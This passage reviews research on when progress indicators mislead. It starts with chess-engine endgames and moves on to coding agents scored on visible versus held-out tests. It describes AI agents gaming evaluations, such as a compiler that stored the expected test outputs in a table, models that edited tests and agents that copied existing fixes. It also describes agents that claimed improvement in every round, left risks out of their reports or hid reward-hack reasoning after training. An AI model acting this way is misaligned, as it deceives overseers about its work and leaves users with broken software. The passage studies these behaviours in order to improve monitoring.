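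In the forum discussion *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD*, Su (2019) gave essentially this explanation and proposed a tiebreaker. The search would add a bonus of 0.001 points divided by the number of half-moves to the end of the line. Mate in 10 takes 19 half-moves and would earn about 0.00005, while mate in 30 takes 59 and would earn about 0.00002. A bonus this small would almost never make Leela prefer a draw, but ordinary errors in its estimates could easily hide it.

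Leela had trouble even with tablebases attached. The Syzygy tablebases it normally uses record whether a position is won and how far away the next capture or pawn move is, but not the distance to mate. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), one user suggested that tablebases with the distance to mate would make Leela's wandering less noticeable. Another recalled that a version of the engine Komodo with a similar search method behaved the same way, which suggests that Leela's neural network wasn't the only cause.

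The developers added an output, called the moves-left head, that predicts how many half-moves remain in the game. When Leela is winning, the search can use this prediction to give a small bonus to moves that should end the game sooner. KataGo's reward for points similarly gives it a reason to prefer some winning moves over others. According to a user in *Lc0 Game Length*, the new output didn't seem to make Leela stronger, but it reduced the trolling. Another user pointed out that the length of a game can differ greatly from the distance to mate if testers stop games once one side is far enough ahead. The prediction is therefore a rougher guide to progress than a tablebase.

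When a user called 123 (2020) asked Leela's mailing list *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, Dietrich Kappe asked whether they meant results or aesthetics. He wrote that the results were already quite good.

### How often Leela threw away a win or a draw

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) of the University of Alberta measured those results in nine endgames with three or four pieces. They gave Leela every position in which the choice of move could change the result, and Leela chose one move in each. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

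They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training, with and without search. Each simulation in the search extends one line of play and evaluates where it leads. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis with the same title, gives the fuller counts. For the six four-piece endgames, with 20.6 million positions in all, they add up to:

| Simulations per move | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
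|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061,880 (10%) | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.003%) |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

The strong network made no mistakes in 20,743 positions with king and queen against king, even without search. Users had watched an earlier network play aimlessly in elementary wins like this.

The two observations are compatible because the test counts every winning move as correct. A player could move a queen back and forth between two won positions, score 100%, and draw by repetition. Both the paper and the thesis leave measuring how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from mate to future work. The mistake counts therefore show that Leela rarely gave up a win, without measuring how directly it would have won.

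Harder endgames produced more mistakes. Haque also tested about 830,000 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made a mistake in 0.028% of them, roughly 65 times the rate for four-piece positions. The longest win in this endgame takes 131 half-moves. At its start, two of the four available king moves win, one draws and one loses. Leela's network chose a winning move without any search, so it evidently didn't need to calculate the whole win to find a good first move. The test didn't check whether it could complete the win.

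More calculation could also make Leela's choice worse for a while. In another position from this endgame, the network's first choice was a winning move, and the search kept it for the first 36 simulations. The search then switched to moves that only drew, and didn't settle on a winning move again until it had run more than 80,000 simulations. A monitor who treated a longer search as a sign of a better move would have been wrong for most of that time.

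Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, studied won positions in which the weaker side had only a king and a pawn. They checked whether the stronger side was attacking the pawn, something any club player would notice. An attacked pawn was a good sign in all eight endgames they tested, since it was less common among Leela's mistakes than among its correct moves. With a rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 3.4% of the mistakes and 29% of the correct moves.

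For Stockfish, the pattern reversed in two of the eight endgames. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, the difference was small, with the pawn under attack in 30.7% of its mistakes and 29.1% of its correct moves. With a queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of its mistakes and 57.5% of its correct moves. Stockfish made mistakes in only 0.4% of the positions where it was attacking the pawn, but that was about five times the rate when it wasn't. Both engines played without search in this comparison, and Stockfish was set to a rating of 2850, far below its full strength, so its normal play may not have the same weakness.

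### Hidden progress and no progress

Suppose two players each start 31 moves from winning the rook. After 20 moves, neither has captured anything. The first has played perfectly and needs 11 more moves, while the second has kept a winning position but still needs 31. A spectator who counts pieces sees no difference, and an engine's estimated chance of winning could be close to 100% for both, but their distances in the tablebase differ by 20 moves.

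A monitor who stopped the first player would throw away 20 moves of real progress. The second player's position is still theoretically won, but 20 moves plus the 31 still needed is 51, one more than the 50-move rule allows. Up to move 19, perfect play could still have won within the limit. A system with no reason to hurry can therefore do harm if it doesn't account for a deadline that matters to its users.

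Browne, by contrast, had every reason to hurry in his first game but couldn't see how, so a bonus for faster wins wouldn't have helped him. If such a bonus makes a system finish sooner without making it better at winning, it was probably slow because speed wasn't rewarded. Users' reports about the moves-left output fit this explanation, but nobody in the Alberta studies tracked Leela's distance to mate through whole games. Most tasks have no tablebase, but a monitor can still reward speed or set a deadline and see whether the pace changes.

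## Controlled experiments on coding agents: visible and held-out tests

Software has no tablebase, but researchers can compare a program's scores on visible and held-out tests. SpecBench (Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, which takes about 110,000.

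For each task, the agent gets a written specification, unfinished starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combine the same features in the way a user would. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible. The researchers measure the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

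where each $s$ is a pass rate. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

### A database that works one feature at a time

One task is the database described earlier, whose 15 visible tests check each command of the query language SQL separately. Agents often wrote separate code for each command, and one such program passed every visible test.

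The agent's database program failed on queries that joined tables and then grouped the result, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added. For example, to find which departments employ more than ten people, a database has to join the employee and department tables, group the result by department, and drop the small groups. The program passed all 15 visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65 points. That figure is rough, because the task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. Still, anyone watching only the visible tests would have seen no sign that the program's parts didn't work together.

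### Task length, skill and search

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with models from several other companies. Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those tests barely separated good programs from bad ones.

The gap grew with the length of the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length (the abstract gives 28), or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the operating-system kernel. Length leaves most of the variation unexplained ($R^2 = 0.21$). Some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide into independent pieces. The trend is clearer in the largest gaps, which were 21 points among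 tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of over 25,000.

More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test results. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with low and high MMLU scores did about equally well on the visible tests, but the higher-scoring models passed more of the held-out tests. Passing all the visible tests was therefore better evidence of a working program when the model was stronger, which is the opposite of what one would expect if skill itself made the indicator misleading.

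However, MMLU is a crude measure of programming skill, and the comparison covers only a few models. Even Claude Code running the strong model Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points in a comparison of search methods.

Nearly every run reached the top of the visible scale, so the gap nearly equals the share of held-out tests that failed. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps therefore shows little more than that they write better programs. Similarly, the finding about length may mean only that long programs are harder to get right. Both findings still matter for monitoring, because the visible score did not show that stronger models did better or that longer tasks were harder.

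The researchers also tested whether agents would close the gap if they worked longer, using three ways of organizing repeated attempts. In the simplest, the agent keeps revising one program. The second does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. The third, AIDE, explores several branches and usually extends the one that scores highest. None of them removed the gap. In several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on, perhaps because agents kept adding fixes for individual tests without repairing the underlying design.

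The effect of each method depended on the agent. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE, while OpenCode had its largest gap between visible and held-out scores with AIDE. Choosing programs by visible score can preserve real improvements as well as changes that help only on the visible tests.

An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, measured the effect of longer searches more directly. Agents tried to speed up short routines for graphics processors. They could see how fast each routine ran by itself, but not whether it sped up the training of a whole AI model. After 10 steps of optimization, 26% of tasks showed a visible gain but no real one. After 100 steps, 58% did.

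Zhao and colleagues count all these cases as reward hacking, which may be too harsh. If a routine takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, and ordinary variation between runs could hide that saving. Some of the increase may also have come from tasks that had no visible gain at step 10 and so couldn't yet count as reward hacking. But agents that ran for 100 steps clearly produced many improvements that existed only on the visible measure.

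Showing agents more demanding tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. On a C compiler, it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The extra tests seem to help when the agent could have built the combinations but had no reason to, though they can't give it an ability it lacks.

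*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests the effect of visibility more cleanly, with the same tests visible in one run and hidden in another. Agents handled a series of requests, starting from code written by either agents or people. Seeing the tests for behaviour that had to keep working raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The gain was about equal for both kinds of code, so the difference in scores between them stayed about the same. The visible tests showed agents when they had broken something and contained names and conventions that later requests relied on. Visible tests can therefore improve the software even though scores on them overstate its quality.

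### Bugs and gaming

The most blatant failure in SpecBench was a supposed compiler that didn't compile anything. Codex had stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a table, which made up most of the 2,900-line program. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the table over the real compiler because its visible score was higher, although it was the worse program.

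Such deliberate exploits were rare in the programs Zhao and colleagues examined. Far more often, features that worked individually failed when combined, as in the database, or the program mishandled unusual cases. With these failures, the agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but it had little incentive to look beyond the visible tests.

The compiler that Carlini's team of agents built is a useful comparison, because nobody developed it for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for the C compiler task and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well, including those that combined features. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defined the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on a test suite that only checks whether valid programs run correctly.

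The 14.5-point gap may be an underestimate, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the suite that the developers had already used. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed only about 66% of the other 149. A test is only held out if the agent hasn't seen it, and widely used test suites are hard to keep out of development.

Tests can also miss problems in repairs to existing software. *SWE-Gate* (2026) checks whether a repair fixes the reported problem, then uses separate tests to check whether it respects the kinds of constraints that come up in code review. The agents' instructions included these constraints. Across four models, 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the first set of tests (34%) failed the second. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 67 of 227 (30%). These numbers don't show whether an agent ignored a constraint, misunderstood it, or tried and failed to meet it.

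*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true outcome is easy to check. A model gets a few numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It submits its answer in one file and can also edit the file that contains the test. The visible reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate check, which the model never sees, compares the answer with the original numbers and target. If the test passes but this check fails, the model has changed the test or the problem.

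The researchers used this to study where gaming comes from. They trained eight small models with passing the test as the main reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the others on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which contained cheating, before giving them the same kind of reward training. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then cheated on more than 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples beforehand, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of problems honestly. The model was under the same pressure to pass the test in both cases, but only in the first had it learned that cheating was an option.

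Ordinary programming problems have no such exact check, so Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, because an honest mistake can produce the same result. One model had to calculate how long a character in a game stays poisoned after several attacks. Its program miscounted when two attacks overlapped, and none of the visible tests included an overlap that exposed the error.

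Another program was supposed to return the largest number smaller than its input that divides the input evenly. The visible tests used only the inputs 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The program returned 1 for every input, with a code comment that this was to make the test pass. Both programs would contribute to a gap between visible and held-out scores, but only this one was written to game the tests.

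To tell such cases apart, the researchers had another language model read each program together with both sets of tests and look for copied test values and constants chosen to pass. Its judgements agreed moderately to well with people's labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, the share of visible passes that involved gaming by this measure rose from 4% to 41% for one model during training. On harder problems from the site LeetCode, no model exceeded 14%.

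Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, use a stricter rule based on scoring each program with two evaluators. The lenient evaluator can be fooled because it runs the agent's files in the same environment as the tests. The strict one runs the program in isolation and compares its answers directly. A program counts as a confirmed hack only if it passes the lenient evaluator, fails the strict one, and contains one of three known ways of interfering with the test process.

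Each part of the rule makes up for a weakness in the others. Suspicious code might never run, or might sit beside a correct solution that would have passed anyway. A program might also fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. The researchers checked 400 of the programs the rule had labelled as hacks and agreed with every label, so false positives are probably rare. The check doesn't measure how many hacks the rule misses. Both evaluators use the same test inputs, so a program that hard-codes the answers can pass both. The researchers saw some hard-coding in their Qwen models.

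In one experiment, Hu and colleagues described the three tricks to four small models and trained them on difficult programming problems, using the lenient score as the main reward. The lenient pass rate climbed while the strict one stayed near zero, and almost all of the visible improvement came from hacking. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. The problems were probably too hard for the models to solve honestly, so they had few ways to earn the reward except by hacking.

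Stronger models weren't reliably safer. When the researchers gave other agents ten programs written by a model that had learned to hack, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. Most of the smaller models also stayed near zero, in some cases perhaps because they weren't able to hack. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and had several chances to revise its code after seeing the test results, it hacked in about a quarter of those cases. A low rate on the first attempt may not last once the agent is under pressure to make the tests pass.

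### Gaming across model generations

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs to see whether each new generation of models gamed evaluations more, as would be expected if greater skill made gaming more common. Language models read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had earned its pass. The researchers counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation in a way that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. For example, an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file had an unearned pass but not a violation.

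The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects:

| Developer | Earlier model | Mid-2026 model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The percentages are the shares of passed tasks on which at least one passing attempt involved a violation. For most of the tasks that Fable 5 passed in this comparison, the pass was therefore weak evidence that it could do the work. The agents had usually found the existing fix in the project's history, which the benchmark let them access.

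A model that stops cheating may fail a task it used to pass, which removes the task from the calculation. This explains only a little of the fall, because on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, its violation rate was 11%, compared with 67% for Fable 5. But Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behavior, because the test environments differed and some may have blocked access to the old fixes. The same problem affects the earlier rise. Recorded violations did not increase steadily, but these figures can't show how skill alone affects gaming.

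### Choosing between runs

A monitor can tolerate an inflated score if better runs still get better scores. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two runs with almost identical visible scores differed greatly on held-out data. The agents were improving a program that processes recordings of Quran recitation, and lower scores were better. One Claude run scored 0.044 on the data it could optimize against and 0.080 on the held-out data, while one Codex run scored 0.045 and 0.588. Most of the difference came from errors in deciding when the program should decline to answer. The researchers had told both agents that held-out data existed and that memorizing examples wouldn't help.

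*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question and also covers the newest models. It tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks include designing an aircraft, making a database faster and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. Each model attempted each task eight times. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best attainable result.

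For 21 of the tasks, the researchers used the same formula to score the finished work on both the visible test cases supplied with the task and a hidden set. The visible score was on average 18 points higher than the hidden score. The gap was between 10 and 22 points for every model except Gemini 4 Argon, where it was 35. Fable 5.2, the strongest model, still had a gap of 14.5 points.

The visible scores ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order as the hidden scores did (rank correlation 0.96), so they would help someone choose a model. It was harder to tell which of a single model's runs had gone well, which is what someone monitoring that model needs to know.

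To measure this, Cole and colleagues took the eight attempts by each model at each task and picked the one with the best visible score. In aircraft design, a random attempt scored 29 on the hidden cases, the attempt with the best visible score averaged 50, and the best attempt in hindsight averaged 54. Choosing by visible score therefore captured 83% of the possible gain. Across all 21 tasks it captured about half, but the tasks differed enormously:

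| Task | Gap between visible and hidden scores | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on chess puzzles | 0 points | 99% |
| Designing an aircraft | 13 points | 83% |
| Compressing a record of database changes | 54 points | 7% |
| Detecting faults in unfamiliar machines | 67 points | 0% |

The visible aircraft scores were inflated but still ranked the attempts roughly correctly. In fault detection, every attempt got a perfect visible score, so the score couldn't be used to choose between them. Across tasks, visible scores that overstated the result more were generally less useful for choosing between attempts (a rank correlation of −0.81).

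Software was among the harder areas to judge. One attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases, and choosing attempts by visible score achieved only a third of the possible gain. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It added shortcuts that made individual practice programs faster, and measured its progress only on those programs. It is hard to say whether this was gaming or poor engineering, but the effect on the visible score was the same.

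The researchers found clear attempts to cheat in only 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), far too few to explain an average gap of 18 points. Some of the gap doesn't reflect a fault in the agent's work, because the hidden cases may be harder or deliberately different. The researchers checked this on a task about designing concrete buildings by scoring the best-known designs on both the visible and hidden cases. The agents' scores dropped about 11 points more than those designs' scores, and about half of that difference was related to building size.

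More time improved the hidden results. Fable 5.2 scored 3 points with 1/128 of the normal time limit, 34 with a quarter of it, and 55 with the full limit. The other five models in this experiment also improved. Longer runs can therefore keep improving the work even if, as SpecBench found, they leave a gap between visible and hidden scores, so that the visible score still overstates how good the work is.

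Near the end of a run, however, the visible score was a poor guide to whether the agent should continue. On two tasks, the researchers gave finished runs another hour. They told some agents to check every change against the visible cases and keep the original if nothing was better. These agents resubmitted their original work more often than the others, but they scored no better on the hidden cases. In nearly nine out of ten runs that got worse during the extra hour, the visible score stayed the same or went up.

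## Expert review of agents' code and checks on agents' own reports

SpecBench and similar experiments measure success with held-out tests, which cover only part of what a software project needs. Before a project's maintainers merge a change into the official version, they read the code and consider whether it solves the problem, breaks anything else and fits the rest of the project.

In March 2026 the research organization METR compared maintainers' decisions with results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. Agents try to fix each problem, and the benchmark grades their changes with tests the agents haven't seen. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the reviewers which were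 which.

After adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR found that the reviewers would have merged only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

### Adjusting for noisy reviewers

The reviewers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' merge rates by it. If reviewers accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 35 points.

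Dividing by 68% assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. Let $M$ be the share of changes they accept, $q$ the share that are really good enough, and $f$ the chance that they accept a bad one. Then

$$M = 0.68q + f(1 - q), \qquad q = \frac{M - f}{0.68 - f}$$

With $M = 34\%$ and $f = 0$, this gives METR's answer of 50%. If reviewers accept one bad change in ten, it gives 41%, so the adjustment may slightly overstate the agents' success. METR also told reviewers that the changes had passed automated tests and asked them not to object if a change came without new tests. On the other hand, the agents had only one attempt at each problem, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback.

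### Wrong code and badly written code

A maintainer may reject a change that works. METR's reviewers could object that a change didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests don't measure style, so a rejection for style doesn't show that passing tests has stopped being a sign of working software. Many of these objections matter to a maintainer who has to look after the code for years but not to someone who needs a program to work once.

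However, some changes that passed the tests didn't work, and the mix of faults changed between models. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. The test score overstated the progress of the next model, Claude Opus 4. It passed the tests more often, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality, which the tests couldn't detect.

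METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, and the gap between test scores and reviewers' judgements stayed about the same, so minor complaints about style are unlikely to explain most of the gap. However, a reviewer could give a low progress rating to working code that needs extensive rewriting.

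### Is the gap widening?

Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the data are also compatible with no widening of the gap between them. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The gap widened for Sphinx and pytest and seemed to narrow for scikit-learn.

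Even a widening gap wouldn't prove that test results had become worse at telling good changes from bad ones. To measure that, researchers would have to know how reviewers judge changes that fail the tests as well as those that pass. METR's main analysis assumed that reviewers would reject every change that failed.

The results do show how the choice of standard affects a comparison between models. METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which each model succeeds half the time:

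| Model | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both standards put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, but GPT-5 drops from second place under one to a tie for last under the other, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code quality was much worse than Anthropic's models'. The individual estimates are imprecise because SWE-bench Verified contains a narrow range of task lengths. The human-written fixes averaged about 17 lines of code.

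These models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study can't show how often maintainers would accept the work of today's agents. METR also didn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR thought better prompting might solve many of the quality problems.

### Tests that reject correct work

A benchmark's tests can also reject a correct solution. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change.

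OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* suggests that such errors are more common. It describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI focused on the problems most likely to have flawed tests, while METR's 31 changes came from only three projects and weren't a random sample. A flawed test also doesn't reject every correct solution. But if METR missed some valid changes, the true gap between test scores and merge rates is smaller than 24 points.

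OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark on which Luo and colleagues found agents copying existing fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and the engineers counted 249.

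Some tests required details the instructions hadn't mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents. The engineers may have been better at noticing what a test failed to check, which is harder than noticing that a test rejects a working program.

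The benchmark's top scores are hard to explain by honest work alone. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, yet the engineers judged 34.1% of tasks to be broken. Weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, but in the other 25% or so, a correct solution might well fail. A model that passed every task outside that 25% would score about 75%, so a model that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least about a fifth of the tasks within it.

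Some of those passes could be luck, since a model may happen to choose the implementation that the test expects. Copying the project's own fix would work more reliably, because the tests were written to check that fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories. When a task's tests are too strict, a pass may therefore be a sign of copying, and an honest solution may be more likely to fail. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

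Code can also pass nearly all of its tests without solving the main problem. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, gave an agent several failed attempts at each of four problems in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and had it write a new solution to each. All four solutions failed, although they passed 76 of 79, 21 of 22, 99 of 100 and 47 of 52 relevant tests. If most tests check features that already worked, even a change that fixes nothing can score this high.

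A result of 99 out of 100 tests passing doesn't show whether the failing test exposes the central fault or wrongly rejects correct work. Reading the failing test may answer this, but that takes more expertise than reading the count.

### An agent that always reported improvement

An agent's own account of its progress takes even less expertise to read. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes a test of such accounts on a small website meant to get visitors to sign up. In each run, an agent made six rounds of edits and explained after each round why the changes should increase signups. The researchers measured the effect with simulated visitors, whose responses the agent could not access. These visitors responded to the clarity of the invitation to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps in the signup process, and the length of the text.

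The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its claims gave no information about which edits had worked. In fact, 56% of its edits left signups unchanged or reduced them.

In one run, the agent's first three edits removed unnecessary steps and rewrote a dull page, raising signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise and another input box. These changes sounded just as sensible, but signups fell to 91. The first edit was a real improvement in every run, because the original site had obvious faults. A monitor who checked only the early reports would have found them accurate, and might have stopped checking just as they became unreliable.

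When the researchers kept every edit that the agent endorsed, signups peaked at an average of 95 and ended at 77. They then had a stronger AI model decide which edits to keep. They let it read the whole site and every change, told it to reject edits by default, and warned it about decorative additions. This reviewer accepted 63% of the helpful edits and 40% of the others, so its approval was some evidence that an edit helped. Still, on average 44% of the edits it accepted reduced signups.

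Some of its apparent mistakes were reasonable. For example, it rejected an edit that removed a verification step because the change would let in unverified signups. The simulation counted the edit as an improvement because total signups rose by 7, but the simulation was only an indicator of what a real business would want.

The same reviewer made no mistakes on another task, where success meant meeting a written checklist with items such as an email box and 40 to 80 words of text. The checklist gave the reviewer all the information it needed, while the earlier task had required information about visitors' behaviour that wasn't on the website. Keeping every edit the agent endorsed still worked badly on the checklist task, because half of those edits achieved nothing.

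This was a small pilot, with one agent and three runs for each way of choosing edits. The researchers wrote the rules that governed the simulated visitors, so we can't infer from the 56% figure how often agents' claims are wrong elsewhere. They also changed their definition of false progress after registering the study. The original definition counted only edits with exactly zero effect, which would have left out all the harmful edits that the two AI judges accepted.

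### What agents leave out of their reports

An accurate report can also leave out what a supervisor needs to know. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, recorded agents working on 37 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to write 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what risks remained. Another language model then tried to answer the questions from different parts of the record, and the researchers also asked the agents directly.

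| Source of the answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

Reports could be incomplete even when the repair succeeded. For 30 problems that held-out tests confirmed as fixed, 57% of the final questions could be answered correctly from the reports, compared with 92% from the full record. In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django discovered that changing a password could cause a server error when certain users next opened the site on another device, but it left this out of its progress reports. The agents could usually answer such questions, but a supervisor has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

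More than half of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned but didn't explain in enough detail. Adding another brief mention made no detectable difference, while adding the relevant evidence raised the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. Checking whether a report mentions each failure would therefore overestimate how much a reader can learn from it.

A supervisor doesn't need to know everything an agent did, so the overall gap exaggerates the practical problem. But the gap was still 36 points on questions that two language models both classified as relevant to supervision. Xu and colleagues didn't test human readers, who might notice different things or skip parts of a long report.

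Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make such omissions worse. Google analysed a small training run of this kind and found that the model's use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while the share of reward hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

### Six weeks of approved work

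*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* also describes the real project that the website experiment grew out of. For about six weeks, one AI agent directed others in running a consumer web service. The system judged its own work at the end of each cycle and accepted the work if that cycle had produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and the number of pages listed by search engines stayed at zero or didn't grow.

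The agents noticed the stagnation but carried on, because an analysis of why nothing was improving also counted as new analysis. After the operators began judging cycles by signals from outside the system, the agents switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. A single project with no comparison group can't show that the new standard caused the switch.

The test pass rate for Carlini's C compiler, another long project built by agents, was much more informative. It overstated how well the compiler worked, but the tests at least ran actual programs. The web service's perfect record of accepted cycles measured only whether the agents kept producing analysis, which they could do indefinitely without attracting any users.

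## Studies of monitors who must decide while the system is running

A monitor who can stop a run can mistakenly stop one that is succeeding by a method the monitor can't follow, or let a failing one continue because it appears to be going well. The second mistake happened with the web service whose agents approved their own work for six weeks. The commentators at AlphaGo's first game in 2016 were unsure who was winning, but their uncertainty did no harm because they couldn't intervene.

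The harm a weakened indicator does depends partly on how often the system fails and what the monitor can do about it.

### What an alarm is worth

This example uses invented numbers. A weak agent fails on 20% of its runs if nobody interferes. Its progress indicator drops in 80% of the failing runs and 10% of the succeeding ones. A strong agent fails on only 5% of its runs, but its indicator drops in 30% of the failing runs and 25% of the succeeding ones. When the indicator drops, the monitor can restart the task from scratch. Less time is left by then, so a restart succeeds 60% of the time for the weak agent and 85% for the strong one.

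| Out of 1,000 runs (invented numbers) | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs with a drop | 160 | 15 |
| Succeeding runs with a drop | 80 | 238 |
| Chance of failure after a drop | 67% | 6% |
| Failing runs without a drop | 40 | 35 |
| Failures that restarting would rescue | 96 | 13 |
| Successes that restarting would destroy | 32 | 36 |

Restarting after every drop raises the weak agent's success rate by 6.4 percentage points but lowers the strong agent's by 2.3. The strong agent fails a quarter as often as the weak one but has almost as many unnoticed failures.

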